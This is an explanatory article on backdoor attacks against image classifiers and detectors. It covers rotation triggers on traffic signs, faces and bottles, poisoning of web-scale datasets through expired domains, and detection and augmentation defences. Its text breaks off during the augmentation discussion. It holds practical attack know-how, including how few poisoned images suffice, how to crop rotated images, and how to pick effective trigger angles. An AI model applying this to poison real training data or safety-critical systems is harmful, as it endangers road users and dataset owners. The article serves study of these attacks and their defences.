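# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers through rotation and other geometric transformations, and the detection of poisoned training samples

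## What is a backdoor attack on an image classifier, and who could carry one out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of road sign. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker, called the target class, whenever the picture contains a feature the attacker picked, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the classifier behaves normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the examples the classifier learns from. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels, a sticker on a real object, or just an unusual angle, which is harder to defend against.

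### How a few images plant a second rule

Most image classifiers today are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. A developer collects training images, each with a label that names its class, and a training algorithm searches for parameters under which the network's answers agree with the labels. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the network $F_\Theta$ turns an image into a list of probabilities, one for each class, and training looks for

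$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ training images and $z_i$ is its label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the label. Once training is over, the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

The loss measures correctness only against the labels, so if a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", the answer "stop" counts as a mistake. Scattered labelling errors do little harm because they have nothing in common, but an attacker's mislabelled images share a feature. Suppose that every mislabelled stop sign also has a yellow square on it. The square appears on almost nothing else, so a network that connects it with "speed limit" lowers its loss on all of these images at once, without raising its loss on ordinary images. In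 *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) identify this rarity as what makes a good trigger, because a network can learn the attacker's rule from a feature that rarely occurs in ordinary training images and still perform normally on other inputs.

The yellow square comes from BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the attack. Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false digit on at least 99.91% of the images with the bright pixel. They then attacked a system that finds and classifies US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The system classified 90.3% of the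 altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a system trained without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it does show that a trigger planted with edited images can carry over to a physical object.

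There is also some direct evidence for a second rule. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network (one of the layers that pick out visual features), Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that were active only when the trigger was in the image, while the other units behaved as before.

In the BadNets experiments on MNIST, Gu and colleagues thought it notable that the attack worked when altered images made up "only" 10% of the training set. Later attacks work when a small fraction of 1% of the training images are altered.

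### What the attacker controls

BadNets is also a poor guide because its attacker does the training. It assumes a customer who pays a cloud service to train a network or downloads a finished one, so the attacker can change the training settings or even write the parameters by hand. In some of the MNIST runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the settings before training would converge.

Most work on poisoned training data assumes a weaker attacker, who can only add or alter some of the training images, while someone else chooses, trains and deploys the network. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) showed early on that injecting a small number of images was enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer on more than 90% of triggered inputs. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) still assumes the same restriction, with the attacker contaminating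 a public dataset.

Papers that give the attacker the same access can still make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the network's architecture or parameters. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes one who knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the defences that may be in place, and who may tamper with up to half of the dataset. Assuming an uninformed attacker makes the test harder for an attack, because it must succeed without inside information. A well-informed attacker is the harder test for a defence, because a detector that catches an uninformed attacker may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

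The attacker needs to control training data and also to present the trigger to the finished classifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. An attacker with no control over the deployed system can still upload a picture to it or place an altered object where its camera will see it.

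In the simplest attack, the poison samples, meaning the training examples that the attacker has altered, carry false labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that a person who looks through the data and sees a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign will suspect something. It proposes a clean-label attack, in which the labels stay correct because the attacker puts the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. With no further changes, the network could recognise these images by their ordinary content and would be unlikely to learn to rely on the trigger. To make the trigger easier to learn than the content, the attacker also distorts the images, either with small calculated changes to the pixels or with an image-generating model, until they are hard for a network to classify but still look plausible to a person.

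According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks usually need more poison samples and succeed less often than attacks that mislabel them. But *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires the attacker to have only some representative examples of the target class. Mislabelled poison samples are often the easiest for automated filters to find, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). The rotation attacks of Wu and colleagues on classifiers mislabel their poison samples, so if the survey is right, those samples should be among the easier ones to detect.

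### Measuring an attack and a detector

The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. Wu and colleagues write it as $\rho = m/(n+m)$, where $m$ is the number of poison samples and $n$ the number of clean ones. One dataset they use is GTSRB, which has 39,211 training photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. A poison rate of 0.01% in GTSRB is about four images, so someone checking the training set by eye would look through roughly 9,800 images, on average, for each poisoned one.

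Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test images without the trigger. In the same work, a GTSRB classifier trained without a backdoor reaches 97.68% and misclassifies about 293 test images. A backdoor that lowered this accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would add about 13 errors, which would give a developer little reason to investigate.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Qi and colleagues define it as

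$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{P}\left\{F(\mathcal{T}(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, $F$ gives the model's answer, $y$ is the true class and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, on which a correct answer would otherwise pass for a successful attack. ASR means little without clean accuracy beside it. A broken model that classified every picture as a speed-limit sign would score 100%, and its owner would throw it away. An attacker wants a high ASR together with a clean accuracy close to that of an honest model.

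A detector's detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of poison samples it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it wrongly flags. If a detector flags three of the four poison samples in GTSRB and 1% of the clean images, its TPR is 75% and its FPR is 1%, but only three of the about 395 images it flags are poison. One poison sample also remains in the training set, and whether that is enough for the attacker depends on the attack. With only four poison samples, TPR can change only in steps of 25 percentage points, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a detector is.

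Many detectors search for poison samples in the latent representation, the vector that a network computes for an image just before its last layer. Qi and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final linear layer $l$, so the latent representation of an image $x$ is $h(x)$ and the output is $l(h(x))$. The last layer uses $h(x)$, a summary of the image, to choose a class. If the network assigns poison and clean samples to the same class in different ways, the difference may be visible in $h(x)$.

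### How the images could get in

In laboratory studies, researchers edit their own copy of the dataset and assume that an attacker would have the same access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that a very large literature starts from this assumption, and asked whether an outsider could get altered examples into a dataset that other people use.

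An outsider could poison large collections of web images for little money. Such a dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a web domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can serve different images from the old addresses. The user can't detect the change unless the list includes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 US dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They bought a few domains themselves, served error messages instead of poisoned images, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have tampered with.

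An attacker who works this way cannot edit the captions, but this is a milder restriction than the clean-label setting. The attacker can look for addresses whose captions already name the target class and replace the pictures behind them, which produces mislabelled poison samples without changing any labels. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M. In 60% of attempts, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, made the trained model misclassify a particular chosen image. The attack targeted individual images and used no trigger, so it supports the claim about access more directly than any claim about backdoors.

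Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset came out. In one dataset of about three million images, a comparison of image content left a single match, a domain owned by a squatter who was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M. These findings describe the situation in 2022 and 2023. Six of the ten datasets in the original study have since adopted integrity checks, but three newer datasets added in a later version of the paper came without hashes.

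Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and give three documented cases: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and unknown parties submitted doctored ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. None of these attacks involved an image classifier or, as NIST describes them, a planted trigger. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. The public could not use this route to poison a traffic-sign classifier that a company trains once, on photographs from its own cars.

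*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found some cases of poisoning in practice, and also of evasion, which means altering a model's inputs after training. Another survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), however, suggests that practitioners' fairly low concern may be justified, because they give outsiders little access to their models. That argument applies less to poisoned data, since an attacker who buys an expired domain doesn't need access to the model during training. The threat is therefore most credible where developers scrape images from the web or pay strangers to collect and label them, and much less credible where they take and label the photographs themselves.

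### Three defensive aims

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. Someone who has a suspect training set can try to find the poison samples before anyone relies on a model trained on it. Qi and colleagues take this approach. Their defender can inspect and edit the data, train any number of models on it, and use a reserved clean set, which is a small collection of images trusted to be free of triggers. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs, 250 to 2,000 clean images can be enough. Cleaning the data doesn't tie a developer to a particular network, so they can search for poison with a small model that needs little compute and then train a large one on the remaining samples.

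Someone who has downloaded a trained model has no training data to clean and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. Some defences try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, and others compare its internal workings with those of clean models. A positive result is a good reason to repair or discard the model, but it does not identify the poisoned training images.

The remaining aim is to reject individual triggered inputs at run time. The backdoor stays in the model, but the defender tries to stop anyone from using it. The defender also has less information than when checking training data, because a training example has a label that may clash with the picture, whereas an incoming image has no label. Wu and colleagues tested all three kinds of defence against rotated triggers. Detection rates for different kinds of defence are not directly comparable, because finding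 90% of the poison samples in a dataset is a different task from catching 90% of the triggered images at a camera.

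## How is a rotation backdoor planted, and how often does it work?

To plant a rotation backdoor, an attacker takes an ordinary picture, rotates it by a fixed trigger angle, labels it with the target class and adds it to the training set. With about four such pictures in a training set of roughly 39,000, Wu and colleagues made a traffic-sign classifier mistake 69.25% of stop signs rotated by 45 degrees for "speed limit 20" signs. With about twenty pictures, the classifier did so for 90.00% of them. Small angles are much less effective. Most of the evidence comes from one research group working with small datasets.

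### Making the poison samples

Most stop signs stand upright, so a stop sign rotated 45 degrees is rare enough to make a good trigger. Other geometric changes can also be rare, but they are harder to produce in front of a camera. If the trigger were apparent size, for example, the sign would grow in the picture as a car drove towards it and would be the right size only for a moment. Wu and colleagues chose rotation because the sign's angle stays roughly the same while the car moves.

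Researchers had already tried to fool trained classifiers by rotating images, without changing the training data. This is difficult with real objects because rotation offers very little to adjust, and a slight change in the scene can stop a carefully chosen angle from working. An attacker who poisons the training set can choose an angle and make the classifier learn to misclassify images at that angle, rather than search for one the classifier already gets wrong.

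Write $R_\beta(x)$ for the image $x$ rotated by the trigger angle $\beta$. With $n$ clean images and $m$ poison samples in the training set, the training algorithm looks for

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(x_i, y_i; \theta\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\left(R_\beta(x_j), y_t; \theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y_i$ is the correct label of the clean image $x_i$, $y_t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is the loss. The first sum is the loss on the clean images and the second is the loss on the poison samples. The developer minimises both by training in the usual way, without knowing that the second is there.

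A sum of four terms can matter beside a sum of 39,211 partly because of how the loss is calculated. The loss for each image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its label. A clean image whose correct label gets a probability of 99% adds about 0.01 to the total. A poison sample whose false label gets a probability of 1% adds about 4.6, as much as about 460 of those clean images. So once the network fits most clean images well, the few poison samples whose false labels it hasn't yet learned make up a disproportionate share of the remaining loss. Wu and colleagues also draw on a 2021 proof by Manoj and Blum that a model can combine a function that behaves normally on clean inputs with another function of the attacker's choosing. The proof makes this kind of backdoor plausible, but experiments are needed to find out how few rotated signs it takes.

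Ideally, a poison sample would show a tilted sign against an upright street. Such an image is hard to fake, so Wu and colleagues rotated the whole picture and relied on the backdoor carrying over to tilted objects. Rotating a square picture inside a square frame leaves the frame's corners empty, and standard image software fills them with black. At 45 degrees, the four black triangles cover about 17% of the frame. Clean images don't have them, so a network could learn to associate black corners with "speed limit 20" and ignore the angle of the sign. The attack would then work well on edited test images, which have the same corners, but fail on a real tilted sign, because cameras don't produce black triangles.

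The remedy was to take a larger area of the original photograph than the classifier normally receives, rotate it, and crop the middle to the usual size, so that real background fills the corners. For a square image rotated by an angle $\beta$, each side of the larger area must be $|\cos\beta| + |\sin\beta|$ times the usual length. This factor is about 1.22 at 15 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees, but 1 at 90 degrees, because a square rotated by a right angle leaves no empty corners.

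In a single-class attack, all the poison samples come from one source class, such as stop signs, and the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify only that class when it is tilted. In a multiple-class attack, the poison samples come from many classes, and the attacker wants the classifier to give any tilted sign the target label.

### Success on traffic signs and faces

For GTSRB, Wu and colleagues collected 1,213 extra images of traffic signs to turn into poison samples and left the original training images unchanged. Stop signs were the source class in the single-class attack. They tried only one target class, "speed limit 20", to save computing time. The table gives the ASR in per cent at the four trigger angles, with the approximate number of poison samples calculated from the poison rate.

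| Attack | Poison rate | Poison samples | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class | 0.01% | 4 | 14.69 | 61.97 | 69.25 | 64.81 |
| Single-class | 0.025% | 10 | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
| Single-class | 0.05% | 20 | 65.92 | 87.16 | 90.00 | 92.46 |
| Multiple-class | 0.30% | 118 | 32.27 | 59.74 | 61.67 | 65.39 |
| Multiple-class | 1.00% | 396 | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
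| Multiple-class | 3.00% | 1,213 | 71.96 | 87.87 | 88.87 | 88.30 |

Increasing the rotation from 15 to 30 degrees raises the ASR sharply, especially when there are few poison samples. With four rotated stop signs, the ASR is 14.69% at 15 degrees and 61.97% at 30 degrees. Wu and colleagues suspect that a network has trouble distinguishing a 15-degree trigger from the slight tilt in many clean photographs. Beyond 30 degrees, the angle matters much less.

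A multiple-class attack needs many more poison samples than a single-class attack. At 45 degrees, about 118 rotated signs of mixed types achieve a 61.67% success rate, while 20 rotated stop signs achieve 90.00%. The gap is probably due to the 118 images being spread over 43 classes, which leaves fewer than three per class. The network also has to apply the rule to every type of sign, whereas the single-class figures cover only rotated stop signs. Which attack is the greater threat depends on the attacker's goal, since someone who only wants cars to ignore stop signs doesn't need the broader rule.

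None of these backdoors lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by a full percentage point. The largest drop, from 97.68% to 96.72%, came from the multiple-class attack at 15 degrees with a 3% poison rate, and amounts to about 121 more errors on 12,630 test images. In 20 of the 24 settings, the drop was below 0.3 points. The attack at 15 degrees is therefore the least successful and, at high poison rates, the easiest to notice.

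The second dataset had 100 training images of each of 100 people from YouTube Faces, a collection of faces taken from online videos. Wu and colleagues further trained two existing face-recognition networks, VGGFace and FaceNet, on these images until both identified every clean test image correctly. One poisoned image among the 10,000 training images is a poison rate of 0.01%. A single photograph turned by 45 degrees and labelled with the wrong identity was enough to make either network misidentify every test photograph of the source person at that angle. With a single photograph turned by 15 degrees, VGGFace misidentified 50% of the test photographs at that angle and FaceNet misidentified 40%.

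The backdoor planted with a single photograph was tested on only ten photographs of the source person. An attack with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed on all ten about one time in twenty. Images from the same video can also look much alike, so the ten may amount to fewer than ten independent tests. The multiple-class results on faces deserve more weight because they cover all 100 people. At 45 degrees and a poison rate of 0.1%, or about ten pictures, the ASR was 94.7% with VGGFace and 97.2% with FaceNet. At 15 degrees, with the same number of pictures, it was only 1.4% and 4.8%. Clean accuracy never fell below 99.7%.

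Wu and colleagues don't report how often a clean classifier gives the target class for a tilted sign or face in either dataset, so some of the results counted as successes could be ordinary mistakes. There are probably few of these, since an ordinary mistake could fall on any of dozens of other classes. The ASR also rises with the number of poison samples at almost every angle, which ordinary mistakes would not explain.

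### A real stop sign outdoors

The poison samples had tilted backgrounds as well as tilted signs, but an attacker on a street would tilt only the sign. To test whether this difference matters, Wu and colleagues rotated a real stop sign to each trigger angle, which they measured with a level app on a phone taped to the sign. They took 30 photographs at each angle and ran them through the classifiers they had already trained on edited images.

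The best attacks worked at least as well on outdoor photographs as on edited test images. The single-class attack at 45 degrees with a poison rate of 0.05% succeeded on 94.44% of the photographs and 90.00% of the edited images. The multiple-class attack at 90 degrees with a poison rate of 3% succeeded on 97.77% of the photographs. With about four poison samples, the 45-degree attack still succeeded on 69.99%. The classifiers recognised every photograph of the upright sign correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that the network learns the tilt of the sign and relies little on the background.

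The evidence for that conclusion is strongest at large angles. At 15 degrees, the smallest angle, the single-class attack with four poison samples never succeeded outdoors, and the success rate of the multiple-class attack at a poison rate of 1% fell from 57.69% on edited images to 14.44%. Across all six poison rates, the success rates of the 15-degree attacks fell by between 14 and 43 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions interfere with small rotations. The upright background outdoors may also contribute, if the network had relied partly on the tilted background in the poison samples to recognise a slight rotation. The multiple-class attack at 30 degrees also did worse outdoors at the two lower poison rates, falling from 59.74% to 36.66% and from 79.54% to 64.44%.

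The outdoor rates are less precise than their decimals imply, because they come from only 30 photographs. All are multiples of one ninetieth, so they are probably averages over three trained classifiers, each tested on the same photographs. The photographs show one sign, and the published examples share one background. The results are good evidence that a backdoor planted with edited images can respond to a real object, but they don't show how often it would work on other signs and streets.

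It is also unclear how well a rotation backdoor works from different viewing directions. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors that uses a mug as the trigger, and argues that a trigger learned from one fixed view becomes less effective when the camera sees the object from elsewhere. The attack therefore includes views from all around the mug in the poisoned samples. A sign tilted by 45 degrees also looks different from the side, but Wu and colleagues give no results by distance or viewing direction. They argue that the angle stays steady as a car approaches, which is reasonable if the car drives straight at the sign but less so if it passes the sign at close range.

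The backdoor still works when image quality is poor. Wu and colleagues degraded the outdoor photographs and gave them to the classifiers from the single-class attack with a poison rate of 0.05%. Compressing the photographs to 10% JPEG quality or adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 reduced the ASR by no more than 10%. Blurring reduced it more, by about 30% as the width of the blur filter grew from 1 to 10, but the ASR then stayed roughly constant up to a width of 43. Blurring reduced the ASR less when the trigger angle was larger.

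### Bottles in an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Wu and colleagues cut 100 bottles out of photographs, rotated them and pasted them into images from PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 classes, so that only the bottle was tilted. In one attack they drew a box around the bottle and labelled it "person". In the other they left the bottle without a box, to train the detector to miss it. They measured detection attack success recall, the share of rotated test bottles that the detector labels as the target class or, in the hiding attack, fails to find. At a poison rate of 1%, the detector labelled 99.0% of the bottles as people at 15 degrees, 99.1% at 30, 99.2% at 45 and 94.2% at 90. The hiding attack reached 84.5%, 92.0%, 92.1% and 94.9% at the same angles, but a clean detector already missed 36.4%, 49.1%, 59.3% and 79.7% of the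 rotated bottles. At 90 degrees the poison therefore hid only about 15 more bottles in every hundred. At 15 degrees it hid about 48 more, but the detector also found only 67.6% of upright bottles, against 85.7% for the clean detector. A developer could easily overlook this drop, because average precision, the usual score for a detector over all classes, did not fall. In a video demonstration with a real bottle that was not in the training set, one poisoned detector labelled the tilted bottle a person with over 80% confidence, and another no longer detected it.

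The poison rate in these experiments is almost certainly 1%, although Wu and colleagues report it inconsistently. They label the same figures as 1% in one table and 0.01% in another, and they also give 0.01% for the bottle video. The training set has about 16,000 images, so 1% means about 160 poisoned images. A rate of 0.01% would mean only one or two, which is hard to reconcile with 100 bottles collected for the purpose. Somebody probably wrote the rate as the fraction 0.01 and then added a percent sign. If 0.01% were correct, the detection results would suggest that one or two pasted bottles can plant a backdoor in a detector, which nobody has shown.

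### Confirmation by others

Wu and colleagues presented their results at a workshop on AI and security in November 2022. The closest thing to an independent check is *BATT*, published the same year by Xu, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, with a trigger angle of 16 degrees and a poison rate of 5%. The ASR was 99.97% on GTSRB and 99.70% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 97.51% to 97.32% on GTSRB and from 92.26% to 90.35% on CIFAR-10. They repeated the GTSRB attack with two other target classes and again reached an ASR of at least 99.90%, which partly makes up for Wu and colleagues having tested only one target class. They also photographed a few real traffic signs with an iPhone. The classifier gave the target class for signs at the trigger angle and the correct class for signs at other angles.

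These rates are far above the 71.96% that Wu and colleagues reached with a multiple-class attack at 15 degrees and a poison rate of 3%. But the two attacks differ in more than the poison rate. Xu and colleagues also rotated all the remaining training images by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept their correct labels, which should make it easier for the network to learn that only a tilt of about 16 degrees indicates the target class. This requires altering the whole dataset, which an attacker who can only add a few images to someone else's collection couldn't do.

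Black corners may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues don't describe removing them, and the corners would be larger at 16 degrees than at 10 or less. A network could have used their size as a cue on the edited test images, though not on the phone photographs. *BATT* therefore confirms that rotation can serve as a trigger, including on real signs. It doesn't confirm the success rates that Wu and colleagues report for a handful of added images, so the evidence for those rates still comes from one group.

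Both studies tested only convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no tests of rotation triggers on vision transformers. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports successful backdoor attacks with other triggers on three transformers in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. The attacks were less reliable on two of the three, ViT-B and DeiT-S. The proposed explanation is that a small local trigger gets diluted when the network combines information from the entire image.

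Because rotation changes nearly every patch, that explanation gives no reason to expect a rotation trigger to be weaker on a transformer, and the trigger might even be stronger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defences that work well on convolutional networks perform significantly worse on vision transformers, so developers can't assume that protection carries over from one design to the other.

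## Which angles activate the backdoor, and does rotating the training images remove it?

A rotation backdoor responds to a range of angles, and it often works best a few degrees beyond the angle the attacker used in training. Rotating the training images at random stops the backdoor at the angles those rotations cover, but it can leave the classifier vulnerable at larger ones. On traffic signs, random rotations of up to 45 degrees cut the success rate of a 30-degree attack from 79.54% to 0.56%, but the backdoor then worked at least half the time on signs tilted by 65 to 80 degrees. Random rotation through the full circle stops it, but also removes the distinction between signs that differ only in direction, such as "keep left" and "keep right".

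### Why a tilt can serve as a trigger

A rotation-invariant classifier assigns a picture the same label at every angle. It couldn't have a rotation backdoor, because it couldn't label an upright sign "stop" and the same picture "speed limit 20" when rotated.

Ordinary networks are not rotation-invariant. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by random angles of up to 30 degrees, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.62% to 75.36%. When they tried 31 angles per image and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle, accuracy was 24.71%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 75.96% without rotation, 67.90% with random rotation and 44.98% when the network had to be correct at all 31 angles.

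Newer networks have the same weakness. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) includes tests of VMamba, a recent design that processes an image as several sequences of patches. After training on 100 ImageNet classes without random rotation, it classified 87.96% of upright images correctly, but only 75% to 77% of images turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Higher accuracy doesn't seem to remove the weakness. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), the internal features of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not follow rotations more consistently.

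Wu and colleagues found that a 15-degree trigger is much weaker than one with a larger angle. This fits a result from different networks, the image-processing parts of current vision-language models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that these compute similar features for an image and a copy rotated by up to 30 degrees, and that the similarity declines at larger angles.

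Strongly tilted signs are also rare in clean training data, so few clean examples contradict the attacker's rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this idea for two-class problems. The memorization capacity of a family of classifiers is the largest number of separate sets of unnatural inputs that the family can label in any way while still classifying natural inputs correctly. A backdoor requires a capacity above zero.

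Manoj and Blum's simplest example is a classifier that adds up weighted features of an image. If natural images never use one of the features, training on them doesn't determine its weight. An attacker can then set that weight by poisoning the training set with a trigger that always pushes the feature in the same direction, without affecting how natural images are classified. Manoj and Blum prove that the number of poison samples needed here doesn't depend on the size of the training set, which is consistent with an attack that works with a handful of images among 39,000. A steep tilt is only loosely like an unused feature, though, because rotation changes nearly every pixel, including the ones that natural images use.

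### A model of tilt

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues use a simple probability model to explain which angles work. They assume that the tilts of clean images follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with a spread, or standard deviation, of $\sigma$ degrees. A poison sample starts as a clean image with some tilt of its own, so the poison tilts follow the same curve centred on the trigger angle $\beta$. A classifier that sees an image tilted by $x$ degrees has to judge which curve the image came from. The best possible classifier gives the target class a probability of

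$$\frac{\rho\, p_{\text{poison}}(x)}{(1-\rho)\, p_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho\, p_{\text{poison}}(x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the poison rate and the two functions $p$ are the heights of the curves at $x$. The published formula has the clean curve in both terms of the denominator. This must be a slip, because the result could then exceed 100%.

For example, with a spread of 5 degrees, a poison rate of 1% and a 15-degree trigger, the clean curve at 15 degrees is at about 1.1% of its peak height, and the poison curve is at its peak. Clean images are 99 times as common overall, so the two kinds are about equally frequent at this angle, and the target class gets a probability of 48%. At 20 degrees, the clean curve is almost zero and the poison curve is at 61% of its peak height, so the probability rises to 95%. With a 45-degree trigger, clean images are so rare at 45 degrees that the probability is almost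 100%.

The table compares the model, with the spread still set to 5 degrees, with the ASR that Wu and colleagues measured for multiple-class attacks on GTSRB.

| Poison rate | Model, 15° | Measured, 15° | Model, 30° | Measured, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 21% | 32.27% | almost 100% | 59.74% |
| 1.00% | 48% | 57.69% | almost 100% | 79.54% |
| 3.00% | 74% | 71.96% | almost 100% | 87.87% |

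The model fits well at 15 degrees, but the fit depends on the spread, which is assumed rather than measured. At a poison rate of 1%, the model would predict an attack success rate of almost 100% with a spread of 3 degrees and 3% with a spread of 10 degrees. Still, one spread roughly fits all three poison rates, which gives the model some support. At 30 degrees, the model overestimates the attack's success. It assumes a perfect classifier with unlimited data, so it ignores the difficulty of learning the rule from a limited number of examples. That difficulty probably limits the attack once the angle is steep enough to be distinctive.

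The model also explains why two different poison rates lead to similar results. In a single-class attack, the poisoned images compete only with clean stop signs. An average class in GTSRB has about 912 images, so ten poisoned stop signs, or 0.025% of the dataset, would be about 1.1% of a class that size. If the model is right, this attack should do about as well as a multiple-class attack at 1%. The measured success rates are 57.03% and 57.69% at 15 degrees, and 79.01% and 80.68% at 45 degrees.

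### Why the best angle is steeper than the trigger angle

Wu and colleagues tested the multiple-class backdoors at 5-degree intervals around the full circle. The classifier with a 15-degree trigger was most vulnerable at 20 degrees. The 30-degree trigger had an ASR of at least 50% from 25 to 45 degrees, and the 90-degree trigger did from 75 to 110 degrees. An attacker therefore doesn't have to tilt a real sign precisely, and tilting it too far is more likely to work than not tilting it far enough.

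In the model, this asymmetry comes from the clean images. Dividing the probability of the target class by that of the true class gives the odds of a successful attack:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\exp\left(\frac{\beta\,(x-\beta/2)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For any positive trigger angle, each further degree of tilt raises the odds that an image is poisoned rather than clean. With a 15-degree trigger and a spread of 5 degrees, each degree multiplies those odds by about 1.8. An image tilted by 20 degrees instead of 15 is somewhat less typical of the poison samples but far less typical of the clean images, so the classifier is more likely to treat it as poisoned.

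In theory, the odds keep rising until the image is upside down, and Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal classifier is most vulnerable at 180 degrees. Real classifiers aren't most vulnerable there because the training set has almost no images at such angles. If 396 poison samples have tilts centred on 15 degrees with a spread of 5, an average of only about 0.5 samples will be tilted beyond 30 degrees. The two curves that the theorem compares are both practically zero at those angles, and a network can't learn the comparison without examples.

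To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues rotated the original training images by random angles drawn from a bell curve, which produced more images at large angles. As they had expected, widening the curve increased the most effective test angle.

The shortage of examples also affects the lower end of the range. For a 90-degree trigger at a poison rate of 1%, the formula predicts that the target class becomes more likely at about 46 degrees, but the measured range starts at 75. For a 30-degree trigger, the formula predicts 19 degrees and the measured range starts at 25. When the trigger angle is large, there are hardly any training images between the two curves, so the formula does little to predict where a real network's decision boundary will be. It is most useful for small trigger angles, where the curves overlap.

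### Predicting strong trigger angles from a clean classifier

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict which trigger angles would work, without planting a backdoor at each one. They rotated images and measured a clean classifier's loss on them against the correct labels. Across trigger angles from 0 to 180 degrees, the attack success rate (ASR) generally followed the logarithm of this loss. The ASR rose steeply within a range of about 20 degrees. In one setting, it was 0% for a 30-degree trigger and almost 100% for a 50-degree trigger.

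On GTSRB, angles at which the clean classifier's loss exceeded 0.1 made good triggers. This threshold is low, since a classifier that gave the correct label a probability of 90% on every image would have a loss of about 0.1. A clean classifier may therefore still recognise most signs at an angle that an attacker can use, so checking that a model recognises signs at that angle does not rule out a backdoor there.

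Loss and ASR both tend to rise with the angle, so their correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. But anyone with a clean classifier can measure the loss, so an attacker could use it to choose a trigger angle and a defender could use it to decide which angles to test.

### Rotating the training images

Developers often alter training images at random so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. Rotation augmentation turns each image by a random angle within a set range. It should weaken a rotation trigger because it adds tilted images with correct labels to the training data, and the attacker relies on their absence.

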